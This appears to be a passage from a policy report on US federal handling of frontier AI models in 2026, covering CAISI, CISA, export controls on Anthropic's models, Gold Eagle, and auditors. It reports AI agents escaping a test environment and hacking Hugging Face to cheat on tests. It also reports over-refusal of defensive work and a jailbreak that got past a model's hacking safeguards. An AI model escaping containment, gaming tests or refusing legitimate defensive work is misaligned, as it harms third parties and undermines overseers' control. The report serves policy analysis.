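Transformer argues that the center has been sidelined and has the right expertise but lacks money, authority and influence. So far the evidence mostly supports this. The administration asked Congress for more money for the center, but it removed one director, failed to replace another and stopped most of the center's model reports. It also gave the NSA, not the center, the leading role in judging models' hacking abilities. Transformer mentions reports that the center will have a "crucial" part in the administration's voluntary standards for AI models, so the center's influence could still grow.

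Critics worry more about independence, and told AP that officials might change or play down the center's findings to please the technology industry. Neither AP nor Transformer gives an example of this, and staff at NIST already work for a political appointee, the commerce secretary. But the move would make such interference easier to carry out and harder to detect, especially while the center publishes so little about individual models. If it published a summary of each evaluation, outside researchers could compare its conclusions with their own tests. Without one, they could not tell whether a reassuring result came from the testers or their superiors.

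## How did the government handle the frontier models of 2026?

The federal government had people who could test the frontier models of 2026, at the NSA and at NIST's testing center, then called CAISI. But a small group of political officials made the main decisions, and CAISI's findings seem to have had little influence on the most drastic one, the June restriction on two of Anthropic's models. Lost expertise is a more convincing explanation for problems at CISA, which defends civilian government networks. It lost about a third of its staff shortly before its workload grew.

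A poor decision about a frontier model has at least four possible explanations. The government may have had too few experts, officials may not have consulted the ones they had, the law may not have allowed a better response, or political or commercial pressure may have outweighed the evidence. Only a shortage of experts would follow directly from the departures since January 2025.

### The NSA gets Mythos before CISA does

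In early April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company did not release it to the public. Anthropic gave it to more than 40 organizations so that they could fix their own systems first. Axios reported on April 21 that CISA was not among them, although the NSA was using the model and CAISI was reportedly testing it.

The government could therefore assess Mythos within weeks, but CISA, its main civilian cyberdefense agency, couldn't use it. Banks and power companies look to CISA to tell them which threats to deal with first. Anthropic had briefed the agency on what the model could do, but CISA's staff couldn't scan software with it. They got full access only in June, about two months after the first organizations, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026).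 Even then, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had not told them clearly how to use the model.

By then, CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce, and its acting director, Nick Andersen, told lawmakers in April that its resources were "more limited than I would like," Axios reported. The administration wanted to cut its budget by as much as another $707 million, roughly a quarter. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that the administration had forced out nearly all of CISA's senior career officials, and that the agency had not had a Senate-confirmed leader since Trump took office. The staffing figures cover all of CISA's employees, including those who work on physical infrastructure, so they don't show how many of the people who left could have used Mythos.

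It is unclear whether the turmoil slowed CISA's efforts to get the model. If the agency had kept its senior officials, it might have asked sooner or known whom to call. But access depended on Anthropic, which was not legally required to share the model, and on the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, who was helping to negotiate for the civilian agencies. His office was also responsible for the missing guidance. Poor coordination at the White House therefore probably explains more of the delay than CISA's staff losses do.

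Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department explains less about how the government handled the company's models than one might expect. The department had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it refused to drop limits on the military's use of its models, but the NSA, which is part of the department, still used Anthropic's Mythos model.

### An order that gave CISA more to do

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, partly because of Mythos. The order required the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to design a voluntary scheme that gives the government up to 30 days to test a model's hacking ability.

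Political pressure affected the order. An earlier draft allowed 90 days for testing, but Trump rejected it because he worried it would stifle innovation, according to the Brennan Center. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as the White House's AI czar in March, reportedly dropped his opposition once the limit was 30 days. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that infighting over how restrictive the scheme should be had delayed the order for weeks.

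A short window may be reasonable, since a three-month delay would be costly for a company that releases new models every few months. But it requires more testers. If the amount of work is fixed, finishing it in a third of the time takes about three times as many people.

The order provided no new money for this work. The Congressional Research Service lists nine tasks in the order and names CISA in five of them. Within 30 days, CISA had to give civilian agencies instructions on protecting their networks and expand the AI tools available to defenders, including rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. It also had to help set up a clearinghouse for software flaws and look for grant money. Within 60 days, it had to help design the classified tests and the agreement with developers.

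The order directed OPM to expand cybersecurity hiring through the Tech Force, but that program had brought in only ten people by late May, about six months after it began, according to Defense One (2026).

The NSA was a sensible choice to judge the models' hacking ability. Its staff include skilled hackers who can work with classified information, and the administration had largely spared it from steep cuts, though it removed some of the agency's leaders in 2025. The disadvantage, as the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out, is that an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian body such as NIST, makes the final decision. Outsiders are therefore unlikely to learn how good the tests are.

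The Treasury's leading role is harder to justify on technical grounds. The Brennan Center argues that the department understands threats to banks but lacks the expertise to lead the government's response to AI. However, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*, companies and infrastructure operators trusted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had also persuaded the White House to take the risk to the financial sector seriously.

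CAISI was already testing frontier models, and some officials thought the order gave its work to a new group, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report. Cairncross and other officials told the center to stop publishing its model reports, reportedly as a pause while agencies carried out the order. The instruction came as officials grew more worried that people could use models like Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

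The order gave new duties to CISA, which had lost a third of its staff, and only a consulting role to NIST, whose center already had the testers. CISA's losses may have weakened the scheme, but they don't explain why the order divided the work this way. It's hard to tell how well CISA has done its part because much of the work is classified.

### Why the administration restricted Fable and Mythos

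Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small number of vetted organizations received it.

On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Bessent to warn that users could "jailbreak" the models, or bypass their safeguards, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours that led the White House to slap* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports, citing a person familiar with the discussions, that the administration had asked Amazon for feedback. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended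 Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

The next day Bessent, Cairncross, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and others met to discuss the warning. Cairncross, Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then joined calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argued that the bypass was narrow. A source at Anthropic told Axios that officials called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw both models, without detailing the threat. Lutnick's letter requiring a license for foreign nationals arrived at 5:21 p.m., and Anthropic switched both models off because it couldn't check every user's nationality.

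Administration officials described the export controls as a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had found the bypass, and that Amodei refused when officials asked him to fix it or withdraw the model (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). "Our number one priority is innovation but our hands were tied," a White House official told Axios. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the problem.

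Officials also complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the June 2 order. That complaint is weak, because the order's testing scheme was voluntary and did not exist yet. Anthropic says it had explicit government approval to release Fable. Another source close to the company said only that officials knew about the release and did not object.

The administration was also worried about China. A couple of weeks earlier it had threatened Anthropic with export controls after learning that a foreign company with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. Officials suspected that a group linked to China had already used Amazon's bypass, according to a Semafor report that Nolan describes, but it was unclear what evidence they had. Anthropic said the White House had never mentioned Chinese access in their conversations.

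### What the technical evidence could show

A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the administration had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt it had "proof." The NSA's conclusions are not public. Proof that the bypass worked would not have shown that it was dangerous, which depends on whether it gave attackers anything they couldn't get elsewhere.

Anthropic tested this in the following two weeks and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws as Fable. Every model Anthropic tried, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an attack. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask. She thought the government's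 response was "way out of line" with the report's contents.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and its comparison doesn't rule out that the bypass also worked on harder targets that only Fable could handle. Amazon's researchers may have tried the bypass only on software with fairly simple flaws, where weaker models would match Fable anyway. A government tester could have checked by repeating the method on better-defended software. Anthropic says the method didn't expose any abilities unique to Mythos, but nothing public shows that anyone in the government had tested this before Lutnick sent the letter.

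The company later proposed a way to score jailbreaks that makes the disagreement easier to follow. The score depends on how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much work it takes to use, and how easily other people could discover it. Amazon's bypass was easy to use, because it essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. That could alarm an official thinking about how many people might try it. But if Anthropic's comparison is right, the bypass adds very little to what attackers can do with existing tools, so the other criteria matter much less.

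CAISI had people who could have explained this. It seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown, and its director, Chris Fall, had been briefed on the model's abilities, according to Transformer. But news reports don't list Fall or anyone else from the center among the officials on Friday's calls. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday, after the decision. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers later tested both the original safeguards and the new ones, and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong." CAISI has not published its own account, but if Anthropic's is accurate, the government's testers did not share the alarm about the original safeguards.

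### Was a lack of experts to blame?

Officials could reasonably have asked for a pause, given that they had one day, a warning from a major technology company and a developer who disagreed with it. Amazon had little obvious reason to exaggerate, because it is a large investor in Anthropic. The effects of a pause were also easier to reverse than those of a serious attack would have been.

The best-supported criticism of the decision is that the officials in charge paid little attention to the answers CAISI already had. A larger CAISI might also have had a quick answer ready. The departures of 2025 may have contributed indirectly, by leaving fewer people near the top of government who could tell a cabinet secretary what to ask. Axios reported that Cairncross's head of policy and Sriram Krishnan, one of the White House's main AI advisers, were about to leave, but they were still in their jobs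 when Lutnick sent the letter, so their departures can't explain it.

The law probably had more effect on the form of the restriction. No statute lets an agency order a developer to fix one safeguard, so the administration used export controls, which depend on the user's nationality. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) notes that it is also unsettled whether those controls cover remote access. A power designed for AI models could have allowed a much narrower remedy.

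Personal hostility probably made an agreement less likely. One source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic and the White House "just speak in different languages." Sacks and other officials denied that the company's dispute with the Pentagon played any part. The large number of senior officials involved fits Transformer's description of a struggle for influence around the president.

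All this assumes that the administration had no strong secret evidence. If the NSA had good intelligence that a Chinese group was using the bypass, the restriction would look much more reasonable, though not telling Anthropic would still be odd. An analyst at CEPA, a think tank, argues that if such evidence existed, the government should have released some of it.

### How the restriction ended

On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of trusted organizations use Mythos 5 again. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable returned the next day. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). He kept the option of restoring the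 controls.

Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it says blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time. The filter also stops more harmless requests from people writing or repairing software. This may be a poor trade if the original bypass gave attackers nothing new, because defenders lose a useful tool and attackers can use another model.

The government gained better access to technical information from the dispute. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its models and safeguards, assign its own staff to work alongside government testers, and provide computing power for their research. These resources are useful to an agency as small as CAISI, but they also make the testers more dependent on a company they are supposed to check. But Ben Murphy, a fellow at the Institute for Progress, warned that the restriction could make other developers less open with the government,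 according to Nolan.

### GPT-5.6 waits for approval that officially didn't exist

Officials had the same worries about OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6. In late June, Cairncross's office and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the company to limit the release to a small group of partners. Axios reported that this was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before release. A source said officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities.

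OpenAI first gave access to about 20 companies, on June 26. Quartz (2026) reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees the government was approving access one customer at a time. According to sources cited by Tom's Hardware, Lutnick had also called Altman to warn against a public release without approval from the relevant agencies. OpenAI complied but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders.

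Axios reported that CAISI did the additional testing and that OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to everyone on July 9. A White House official disputed reports that the administration had given a "green light," saying, "No such permission is required or granted." The official said that companies alone decide when to release their models, and that the tests and meetings were voluntary.

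That accurately describes the June 2 order, which rules out mandatory licensing. But two weeks before OpenAI's limited release, the administration had forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models. An official then told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration. A company that knew this would have taken a large risk by treating Lutnick's call as advice.

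This is the best example of the government using its experts. The limited release lasted 13 days, less than half the 30 days the order allows for testing, so a shortage of testers doesn't seem to have held the model up for long. It is hard to judge from the speed how thorough the tests were, and CAISI has not published the results. Transformer describes CAISI's part in the decision as peripheral, so it may have supplied the evidence while others decided how much was enough.

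The delay may have been worthwhile if the tests led OpenAI to fix something important, but there is no public sign of the results. OpenAI also could not know in advance what its model had to pass, because there was no written standard and the NSA was still working out which models the order should cover.

### Gold Eagle

On July 14 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for reports of software flaws. The June order had required the clearinghouse by July 2. AI models can now find flaws faster than software makers can repair them, and several people may report the same flaw. Gold Eagle is meant to collect the reports, remove duplicates and help organizations decide what to fix first.

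The White House promised that Gold Eagle, its AI-backed initiative to coordinate the handling of cybersecurity vulnerabilities, would work "at a speed and scale never seen before," according to MeriTalk's *New ‘Gold Eagle’ Platform to Fight Cyber Vulnerabilities, White House Says*. The Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department developed it with companies that the White House did not name. NDTV noted that CAISI was not on the list of participants. The administration had not explained which agency would run Gold Eagle from day to day, or how it would protect sensitive data and fit with CISA's existing programs, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

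Experts interviewed in Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the program's promises were overblown but that it could help organizations set priorities. The program CISA and the Treasury launched in August was fairly modest. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* describes it as an extra channel that checks and sorts incoming reports. Reports that meet CISA's requirements become cases in the system the agency already used to coordinate repairs with software makers.

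CISA's staff losses could matter a great deal, because software can remove duplicate reports but people still have to contact the maker of the faulty product, agree on when to publish the flaw and settle disputes about how serious it is. If AI doubles the number of genuine reports, Gold Eagle will pass more cases to an agency with a third fewer people. This is a prediction, because CISA has not published figures that would show whether its backlog is growing. The Treasury had also not specifically requested 2027 funding for the clearinghouse, according to the Congressional Research Service.

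More staff would not solve every problem, because Gold Eagle can't order a company to fix anything. Companies may also hesitate to share what they know. When the program began, Congress had authorized the main legal protections for sharing it only until September 30, 2026, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, conducted the published independent investigation. It found that roughly 700 agents had attacked the company over six days, although people had first believed there were only one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*.

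According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, also found earlier activity by the agents, which had hijacked two user accounts and probed Hugging Face as early as May 13. OpenAI had disclosed some of this activity in August, but researchers said the probing went further than its report described.

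Little is publicly known about what federal technical staff did. Someone notified the FBI before OpenAI noticed what its agents were doing, according to Reuters sources cited in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). CISA, the NSA and Cairncross's office did not immediately respond to questions after OpenAI took responsibility on July 21, according to Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026). Federal staff may have done a lot of work in private, since agencies rarely publish criminal investigations or classified analysis while a case is open. But a panel convened by the FAA published a detailed technical report after the 737 MAX crashes, and there seems to be no similar federal report on the Hugging Face breach.

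The public evidence doesn't support blaming the staff losses. CAISI's researchers had already studied how agents cheat on tests, so the government had relevant expertise, but it is unknown whether anyone asked them to help. A lack of legal power is at least as plausible an explanation, because an agency that can't demand a developer's records has to investigate with whatever the company chooses to share. OpenAI acknowledged some related incidents only after other people had reported them. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, responded to the break-in by calling for mandatory safety tests and mandatory disclosure of security incidents.

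Moussouris, who had criticized the June restriction, told reporters that developers and government evaluators needed ways to contain such agents, monitor them and warn the people affected, and that "none exist today." If she is right, rehiring the people who left in 2025 would not have been enough, because the government had never been able to do these things.

Strict safeguards also hindered Hugging Face's response. The company used a Chinese model to analyze the attack because leading American models could not recognize the work as defensive and would not process the data. When officials press a developer to block more requests, as they did with Fable, they need advice from people who know how defenders work.

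Former officials and security experts warned that agents could get into federal networks in a similar way through old systems, contractors and agencies' own use of AI, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026). If that happened at a civilian agency, CISA would have to help find out what the agents had done, with about two-thirds of the staff it had at the start of 2025.

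## Can contractors, auditors, new recruits or AI tools replace the lost staff?

Since 2025 the administration has turned to young engineers on two-year terms, recruits hired through a faster process at NIST, auditors paid by AI companies, and AI tools. Together they can do much of the technical work that departed employees did, and a few can do things those employees couldn't. But each still requires someone inside the government who can tell good technical work from bad, and the government has been slow to replace the employees who had that skill.

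| Substitute | What it supplies | How soon | Cost to the government | What it needs from in-house experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Force | Early-career engineers for two years | About 500 in the first 11 months | Federal salaries | Training and supervision |
| Direct hiring at NIST | AI researchers for up to a few years | Faster than ordinary hiring | About $455,000 a year each, including computing and contracts | People who can judge the candidates |
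| Contractors | Particular tests and studies | Varies | Varies | Someone to write the contract and check the result |
| National laboratories | Weapons science, classified facilities | Existing ones now, a new one in 12 to 18 months | Tens of millions of dollars a year for a small new one | A sponsor who can evaluate the work |
| Outside auditors | A view from inside the companies | Six companies are due to hire them by December 31, 2026 | Little, if the companies pay | Someone to judge their methods and independence |
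| AI tools | Searching, summarizing, drafting, some analysis | Already in use | Unclear | Someone to check the output |

### The Tech Force is half full

OPM launched the US Tech Force in December 2025 to bring early-career technologists into agencies, aiming for 1,000 people in the first group. About 500 were at work by November 17, 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). Only about 60 had started by June, so the program has since added nearly 90 people a month. At that pace, it would reach 1,000 around May 2027.

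The Tech Force had received 6,000 applications by early 2026, Nextgov/FCW reported, but the delays come after people apply. DOE's chief information officer, Dawn Zimmer, said in June that even after the Tech Force finds a recruit, bringing them on board takes a long time. Pete Waterman, who runs the government's security program for cloud services, wrote that the legal preference for veterans had made hiring difficult, and his agency responded by placing him on temporary administrative leave. To speed up screening, officials planned to have AI agents interview Tech Force applicants on a trial basis, according to CBS News' *AI interviews rolling out for some federal government hires, sources say*.

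Even at full size, the Tech Force would replace only about 6% of the government's net loss of 17,228 computing staff in 2025. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, argues that this is the wrong comparison, because the gaps in technical skills existed for years before the cuts and the program is meant to fill hard-to-staff jobs. The record supports his first point, since the government was attracting fewer than ten new AI PhDs a year before 2025. But the existing shortage, if anything, makes the departures more harmful, because each loss affects a small team more.

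Max Stier, who heads the Partnership for Public Service, told reporters that the cuts had pushed out a disproportionate number of young, technically skilled employees, and that the share of federal workers under 30 had fallen from 8.9% to 7.9%. Some of the new programs duplicate teams that the administration closed. Stier also fears that the new recruits will be loyalists instead of nonpartisan experts, though no one can confirm or refute this from the public hiring figures.

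OPM now wants at least a third of agencies' outside hires to be early-career workers, according to MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Prioritize Tech Talent in FY 2027 Hiring Plans*. Whether early-career workers can replace experienced staff depends on the job. A recent graduate may know the latest language models better than the engineer who left. But a new device reviewer at FDA needs two to three years of training, so a Tech Force recruit in that job would leave at about the time they became fully useful.

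Junior recruits also need colleagues who know what the agency needs. MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Faster Hiring and Stronger Support for Government Tech Talent* describes a GAO review of a research group at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which lost 63 employees in 2025 who had worked on AI full or part time. The IRS had 126 active uses of AI that June and planned more, but it had not identified the skills it needed. An agency that doesn't know which skills it needs would struggle to tell the Tech Force whom to send.

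### Hiring and paying AI researchers

OPM did not design the Tech Force to staff NIST's center for testing frontier models. NIST can hire for the center through a "direct-hire authority," which covers occupations with a severe shortage of candidates, and it used this authority to advertise a technical job on the center's Frontier Assessment team. Managers don't have to rate and rank the applicants, and veterans get no preference, so this removes the obstacle Waterman described.

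Applicants for the job qualify only through experience, so a doctorate doesn't count, though the research done for one presumably can. NIST can extend the appointment for up to four years. Like other new federal employees, the recruit may have to pass a one-year trial first. That may not appeal to someone with a secure job at an AI company.

Direct hiring removes one delay but leaves others, such as background checks. Jennifer Anastasoff, whose Tech Talent Project recruits technologists for government, suggests that agencies ask whether they could hire an interested candidate within two months. If they can't, the candidate may take another job first.

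*NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* (Smith, 2026) reports that the center has also invited guest researchers and nonprofit partners, and that the skills it wanted included biosecurity and structural biology. If it finds people with those skills, they could partly make up for the lack of biologists among the new positions in its 2027 budget request.

Pay is a harder problem. IFP's cost model used the top standard federal salary, $195,200. New PhDs at AI companies frequently earn twice the cap on most federal pay, and senior researchers earn five times the cap or more, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*. Using IFP's figure as the cap, that is about $390,000 for a new PhD and at least $976,000 for a senior researcher, including compensation beyond salary. Some researchers also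 own shares in an AI company, which makes it harder for the government to employ them.

IFP points to two ways around the cap. NIST can create "scientific or professional" (ST) and "senior-level" (SL) positions, which are for leading researchers and other specialists who aren't mainly managers. It can also use the excepted service, whose jobs are outside the normal competitive hiring process. These options help recruit people who are choosing between the government and a university, but they don't come close to matching industry pay. The maximum basic pay for ST and SL jobs was $225,700 in 2025.

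Congress could raise the limits, but the center would also need the money. Ten senior researchers at $976,000 each would cost nearly $10 million a year, which is the center's entire usual appropriation.

Some good researchers will accept lower pay. Anastasoff disputes that pay alone keeps experienced technologists away, and says the mission and working conditions matter too. The Federation of American Scientists notes that many top industry researchers have looked for university jobs, despite much lower salaries, because they want more research freedom. NIST's center could appeal to the same people, but the administration made that harder in June when it stopped the center from publishing most of its reports on individual models.

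### What did the extra research contracts buy?

Between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025, the value of new research and development contracts rose by 72% at FDA and 108% at NIST, two of the agencies that matter most for AI, according to a Partnership for Public Service analysis described by Government Executive. Both agencies were losing about a fifth of their staff around the same time, so contractors seem to have taken over some of the work.

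That may be wrong, because the published percentages don't show what the contracts were for or how large they were to begin with. NIST also runs semiconductor research programs under the 2022 CHIPS Act, and a few large awards for those could double its total without paying for any AI testing. The figures count money when an agency commits it, so a five-year contract can appear entirely in the year it was signed. Fiscal 2025 also began in October 2024, when President Biden was still in office. An analyst could settle the question by reading the descriptions of individual contracts on USASpending.gov, the source of the Partnership's data.

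Across the government, contractors did not replace departing scientists. Agencies committed $16.5 billion to research contracts in fiscal 2025, about $5 billion (23%) less than the year before. Most agencies that lost their own experts also bought less outside expertise. At the CDC, which lost about a quarter of its employees, research contract commitments fell by 79%.

Contracting could still work well for parts of AI oversight. IFP kept its staffing estimates low for research on backdoors and on resistance to attacks because people outside the government can do much of it. Edwards reports that in March 2026 the center began working with OpenMined, a nonprofit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. Projects like this have a clear product that a few specialists can check. Letting contractors decide which dangers to test for is riskier, because an agency without its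 own experts may not notice what the contractors left out.

### Borrowing from other agencies and laboratories

NIST's testing center can get help fastest from experts who already work for the government. Evaluators from agencies such as NIH and DOE can take part in its tests through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). A chemist with a security clearance could join a test within days.

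TRAINS adds no new experts, which keeps its cost low but also means it can't make up for losses at its member agencies. If NIH loses its best virologist, the taskforce does too. The taskforce's experts also have other jobs, and an agency that has lost a fifth of its staff will be less willing to lend someone for a month.

IFP lists similar stopgaps. Other agencies can lend the center employees at no charge or pay it to run tests for them, and universities can lend it academics. IFP considers these measures too piecemeal to support even a minimal version of the center.

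DOE's national laboratories had some protection from the cuts because contractors run most of them, and those contractors don't have to follow the federal pay scale. The laboratories are a natural place to find people who understand nuclear weapons or dangerous pathogens. But overseeing AI would differ from their current AI work, since the Federation of American Scientists notes that laboratories such as Los Alamos and Lawrence Berkeley mostly use AI to speed up scientific discovery.

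The Federation therefore proposes a new contractor-run laboratory for the Commerce Department, which would test models, develop standards and advise on export controls. A pilot with a few dozen people might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The Federation compares the full version to the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. That is about $186,000 per employee, covering salaries and all other costs, which is less than half of what a new PhD can earn at an AI company. A laboratory that paid 700 people close to industry salaries would cost several times as much.

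A new center would also take time to set up. The Department of Homeland Security and NIST each needed about 12 to 18 months to set up comparable centers after announcing them. Developers would release several generations of models in that time.

Federal rules require an agency that sponsors such a laboratory to show that it has enough expertise to evaluate the laboratory. The Federation suggests that a larger version of NIST's testing center could oversee the laboratory. Commerce would then have to strengthen the center before relying on the laboratory, so the laboratory would be better suited to expanding the government's expertise than to building it from nothing.

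### Auditors that the companies choose

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of protection. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor or evaluator to check it again, and make a board committee responsible for fixing any problems.

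The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding, and it originally had no deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on December 3 the companies agreed with the administration's AI task force to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31. They are also to announce a timetable for their technical controls by that date and have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. They aim to hold the first board committee review by the January date too. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is no deadline for an auditor to finish any work.

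Two of the six had already picked outside evaluators. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research will examine whether models, including unreleased ones, could secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Depending on the project, the evaluators can see source code, training data and partly trained models, and talk to the engineers.

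Outside auditors could do more than the staff who left if they were able to watch models being trained. NIST's agreements with developers mainly give its testers access to models, and a tester with only the model can't see how it learned to behave as it does. An auditor watching the training might find the cause of a problem months before release.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September to match Anthropic's plan to give evaluators the same access as employees. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the November agreements fall short of this pledge, even if they satisfy the accord.

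Anthropic's first choice of auditor was Accenture, a consulting firm. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and the two firms already ran a joint business group. Each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. That averages at least $200 million a year each, 20 times the usual appropriation of NIST's center, so the auditors may have far more resources than government testers. But a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that no one should audit a developer from the inside while doing other significant business with it. Accenture may do excellent work, but it could lose a valuable partner if it writes a critical report.

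Even auditors who are financially independent of a company can depend on it for information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an auditor. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors mainly need access to people, because even a million documents can be useless.

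Chiodo also thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. If so, each audit will need many of the people that NIST's center is trying to hire. The accord may therefore make federal recruiting harder by increasing demand for a small group of specialists.

### Who would judge the auditors?

Nobody in the government currently has the job of checking an auditor's work. The accord names no official auditor and sets no common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies are to meet regularly to develop standards themselves. The federal task force that agreed on the deadlines is led by senior political appointees, including the director of national intelligence and Kupor. It is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027, judging by the 120 days mentioned in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces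 AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord has a large gap because it doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's company sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the first appointments support the argument because they show that a research nonprofit with no other business with a developer and a consulting firm in a joint venture with it can both count as its independent auditor.

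If an auditor reports that a company's safeguards work, officials need to know whether the auditor tested the biology filters or only the cybersecurity ones, whether it tried to defeat them or just read the company's test results, and whether the model has changed since. Someone who had run such tests could quickly spot what the report left out. Without that person, the government would know only that the company had paid for an audit and passed.

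Choosing auditors is also a political problem. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long funded work on AI risk. An agency with its own technical staff could judge evaluators by repeating some of their tests, while one without such staff is more likely to judge them by their affiliations.

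The draft Great American AI Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have the government license "independent verification organizations" to audit frontier models. Transformer reports that the federal testing center would move out of NIST but stay in the Commerce Department, where it would issue the licenses and oversee the organizations. Developers would have to use a licensed auditor but wouldn't have to follow its recommendations.

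Licensing auditors would make good use of a small number of federal experts. A team of 30 can't study every stage of training at six companies, but it could set minimum qualifications, inspect a sample of audits and withdraw the licenses of firms that did poor work. The team would need enough skill to redo part of an audit, because auditors would soon learn if nobody could tell when they skipped steps. Without that skill, the government could know too little to question the results, as happened to the FAA with the 737 MAX.

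Democrats won both chambers in November, and most of them objected to the draft's effect on state AI laws (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). A new version would probably have to leave more room for state laws. It could still keep the licensing system, since Transformer's account does not suggest that licensing was the obstacle.

### What AI tools have done for FDA

AI could also reduce the number of experts the government needs. The FDA has tried this on a large scale with Elsa, a language model tool it gave its staff in June 2025.

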